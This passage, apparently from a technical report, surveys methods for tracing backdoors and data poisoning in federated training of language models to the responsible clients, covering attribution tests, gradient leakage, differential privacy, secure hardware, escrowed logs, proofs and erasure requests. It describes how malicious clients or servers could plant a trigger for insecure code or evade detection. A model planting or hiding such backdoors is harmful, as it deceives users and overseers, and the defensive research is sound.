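The other clients' updates cancel on average, leaving client $i$'s update plus some noise. The researchers looked for clients that had trained on watermarked documents, which contain a hidden statistical pattern that a model picks up. They scored the global model for the watermark before and after adding the estimated update, because earlier rounds had already left the watermark in the model. Without this comparison, they flagged at least 57% of the innocent clients, even with direct access to each client's update.

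With ten clients and a language model of about three billion parameters, FedAttr found all three clients with watermarked data in five rounds and flagged no others. It added 6.3% to the training time. When the clients' data were very different, it found only 67% of the clients with watermarked data. A developer could replace the watermark score with a backdoor score, but the method relies on clients following the protocol, which a malicious client might not do.

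Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the averaged estimate reveals about a client's update, and this limit gets tighter as $N$ grows. The limit covers only the averaged estimate, but in the main test the server received 100 sums in each round, each of ten clients' updates. Those sums included enough different combinations of clients for the server to solve for every update exactly. Secure aggregation would then protect very little unless trusted hardware calculated the estimate and hid the separate sums.

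### How stored updates reveal data

An update can contain a client's data in a form that is easy to recover. Suppose a layer computes $y = Wx + b$ from one example. The gradients for row $j$ of $W$ and for $b_j$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_j}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_j}.$$

Dividing the first by the second gives $x$. If this is the model's first layer, $x$ is the client's example. Real updates usually mix many examples and several training steps, which makes recovery harder. Even then, if a language model has a separate table of input tokens and trains with the simplest optimizer, only the rows for tokens in the client's text change, so the update reveals which words the client used.

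Jia and colleagues acknowledge that storing updates adds a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training. An intruder who had access from the start could have copied the updates even if the server hadn't stored them.

The server could store a compressed version instead. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, multiply each training example's gradient by a random matrix $G$ with far fewer rows than columns. This preserves products on average:

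$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Gu)^{\top}(Gv)\big] = u^{\top}v.$$

FLForensics needs only such products, so the same method should work for client updates. With 1,000 numbers per update, the invented run's 12,800 updates would take up about 51 MB. The random error in each product would be around 3% of the two vectors' lengths multiplied together, which could hide a weak attack. Investigators also couldn't replay the server's sums from the compressed log.

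### Differential privacy and the noise seed

Differential privacy limits how much one client's participation can change the outcome. In the client-level version, the server shortens any update above a set length and adds random noise to the total. If $D$ and $D'$ are sets of clients that differ by one client, $\mathcal{M}$ is the training procedure and $E$ is any set of possible outcomes, then

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

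A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure.

Let $E$ be the outcome that the model writes insecure code on most trigger prompts, and suppose this would happen in 1% of runs without client 17. Ignoring $\delta$, client 17 could raise it to at most 2.7% if $\varepsilon = 1$, or 20% if $\varepsilon = 3$. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no useful limit. The protection is also weaker against groups of clients. Ten clients working together, or one person with ten identities, could multiply the probability by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, even with $\varepsilon = 1$.

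The same limit applies to blaming a client. If an investigator initially thinks client 17 is equally likely to have taken part or stayed out, examining the released model can raise the probability that it took part to at most 73% with $\varepsilon = 1$, or 95% with $\varepsilon = 3$. To be more certain, the investigator needs other evidence, such as the client's stored updates, which the limit doesn't cover if noise is added only when the server combines them.

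The noise also affects replay. If $n$ clients take part with equal shares, and $\bar\Delta_i$ is client $i$'s update after any shortening, the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i \bar\Delta_i + z_t\Big),$$

where $z_t$ is the noise. Without a record of $z_t$, the investigator can only check whether the unexplained part of the new model looks like noise of the right size. A dishonest server could hide a small change there.

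Recording the seed that produced the noise restores exact replay, but whoever holds the log can then recompute the noise $z_t$ and subtract it, so the noise no longer protects clients' updates from them. Under secure aggregation, they would still see only the sum of the updates. A common seed such as 0 or 42 would let anyone who guessed it remove the noise. The server also shouldn't choose the seed alone, since it could try many until the noise suited it. The seed could instead be computed from random numbers that several parties had all committed to in advance.

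A counterfactual replay creates another difficulty. If the server repeats a round without client 17, with the same noise and the same divisor $n$, the difference between the two models is

$$w_{t+1} - w'_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\,\bar\Delta_{17}.$$

Anyone who sees both models can calculate client 17's update. Adding fresh noise to each replay would hide it, but averaging 100 replays would reduce the noise to a tenth. It is safer to keep both models in a protected environment, release only the rate of insecure code with some noise added, and count each release against the privacy limit.

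### Secure hardware

Some processors provide a trusted execution environment, which runs a program in memory that the machine's owner can't read and signs a statement, called an attestation, of which program it is running. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) applies this to federated training with differential privacy, where clients verify the attestation and send their data encrypted. A similar server could keep the updates and the noise seed sealed, run a method such as FLForensics inside the environment, and release only the names of suspected clients.

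This is already practical for some workloads. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a production system in which one secure environment on the server coordinates a Python program across others. The program can train or evaluate models. Adding up updates also takes much less work than training. In Gill and colleagues' tests, client training took up to 97.8% of each round.

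Moving the training itself into secure hardware adds more overhead. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the overhead of encrypting everything that enters and leaves the protected area can be substantial, particularly when training uses a lot of data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes training large modern models this way as impractical, and its method recomputes only selected parts of the run inside the hardware afterwards.

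Clients can use secure hardware too. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) tested a trusted recorder that monitored local training on Raspberry Pi computers. It slowed training moderately and used little extra memory, but the models were small. The recorder can show that a client ran the agreed training program, but its attestation would still be valid if the client fed that program poisoned examples. The investigator also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

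### Replay by the client, escrow and proofs

A client could replay its own training and report whether the result matched its original update. The report alone would prove nothing, because a dishonest client could resend the original update. The check therefore needs a witness or secure hardware. The client must also have committed to its data before the original round, for example by publishing a hash, and it must keep the data and use deterministic arithmetic.

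Checking ten random rounds out of 200 would take about 5% of the client's original computation. A client that had doctored its updates in 20 of the 200 rounds would go undetected about a third of the time.

With an escrowed log, clients encrypt their updates, which are decrypted only if something goes wrong. The developer could split the key among five trustees so that any three could open the log. Those three could decrypt just a suspect's entries and leave the rest sealed. The full log would still take up 51 TB in the invented case, and three dishonest trustees could read all of it.

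A malicious client might also put a harmless update in escrow and send a different one to the server. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem. Its system, Arc, has the parties commit to their private inputs, then uses cryptography to check that training, later use of the model and any audit all rely on those same inputs.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to open the log. A proof would show that client 17's update was produced by running the agreed program on the data it had committed to, without revealing that data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes such proofs, extends them to cover where the data came from, and gives federated training as one of the main reasons for using them. But the proofs are slow to generate. At 15 minutes per training step, the figure given earlier for a model with 125 million parameters,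 a client that trained for ten steps in each of 200 rounds would need 500 hours. Like an attestation, a valid proof wouldn't rule out poisoned data.

UTrace, the system by Rose and colleagues, looks for poisoned data. Several servers, rather than the data owners, train the model together. Each owner splits its examples into random-looking shares and sends them to the servers, so that no single server sees the data. The servers also keep a training record, divided in the same way. After a harmful output, they compare its gradient with that of every training example at several points in the run. Each owner's score is the average similarity of its closest matches, 32 of them in many of the tests, and UTrace ranks the owners by score.

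In this method, an example's score doesn't depend on whether someone else sent the same one, so duplicates don't lower each other's scores. If suppliers 17 and 23 had both sent the same poison, both should rank high, even though removing either one alone would have changed nothing.

For a small image classifier, preparing the record took 374 hours without protection against servers that break the protocol and 1,372 hours with it. Each search took 44 to 217 seconds on a fast local network and about two to six hours on a slower one. UTrace found at least 95% of the malicious owners in a standard backdoor attack and almost never flagged an innocent one. It did badly when the attackers altered images subtly and left their labels correct. With four malicious owners, it found none in one such attack and 0.2% in another.

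### Requests to erase data

Rose and colleagues point out that privacy laws may require data owners to delete information after training. UTrace therefore stores compressed gradients, so that investigators can search for the source of a harmful behaviour without the original examples. But those gradients also come from personal data, and they can still reveal information about an example after its owner deletes it.

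Suppose client 17 is a hospital, and a patient asks it to erase a record that it used in 50 rounds. The hospital can delete the record, but the server's log still has 50 updates that depend on it. If the server deletes those updates too, nobody can replay the 50 rounds. If the developer keeps the global model from every round, an investigator can still restart the replay after each gap. Removing the record's effect on the model would require all the clients to train again from the first of those rounds.

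Encrypting each entry with its own key makes deletion easier. On a valid request, the server destroys the key and leaves the unreadable entry in place. If the log's chain of hashes covers the encrypted entries, an auditor can still confirm that nobody has altered the rest. Keeping a plain hash of the deleted record would be less safe, because someone could test guesses against it, especially if the record had few possible values. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this if the hospital deletes the number along with the record.

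A malicious client could also use an erasure request to destroy evidence. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows an organisation to refuse erasure when it needs the data for a legal claim. That exception would probably help once an investigation had begun, but it is a weaker reason for keeping every client's updates indefinitely in case someone later discovers a backdoor. The developer could set a retention period before training and tell the clients about it, but a backdoor found after that period might be impossible to trace to a client.
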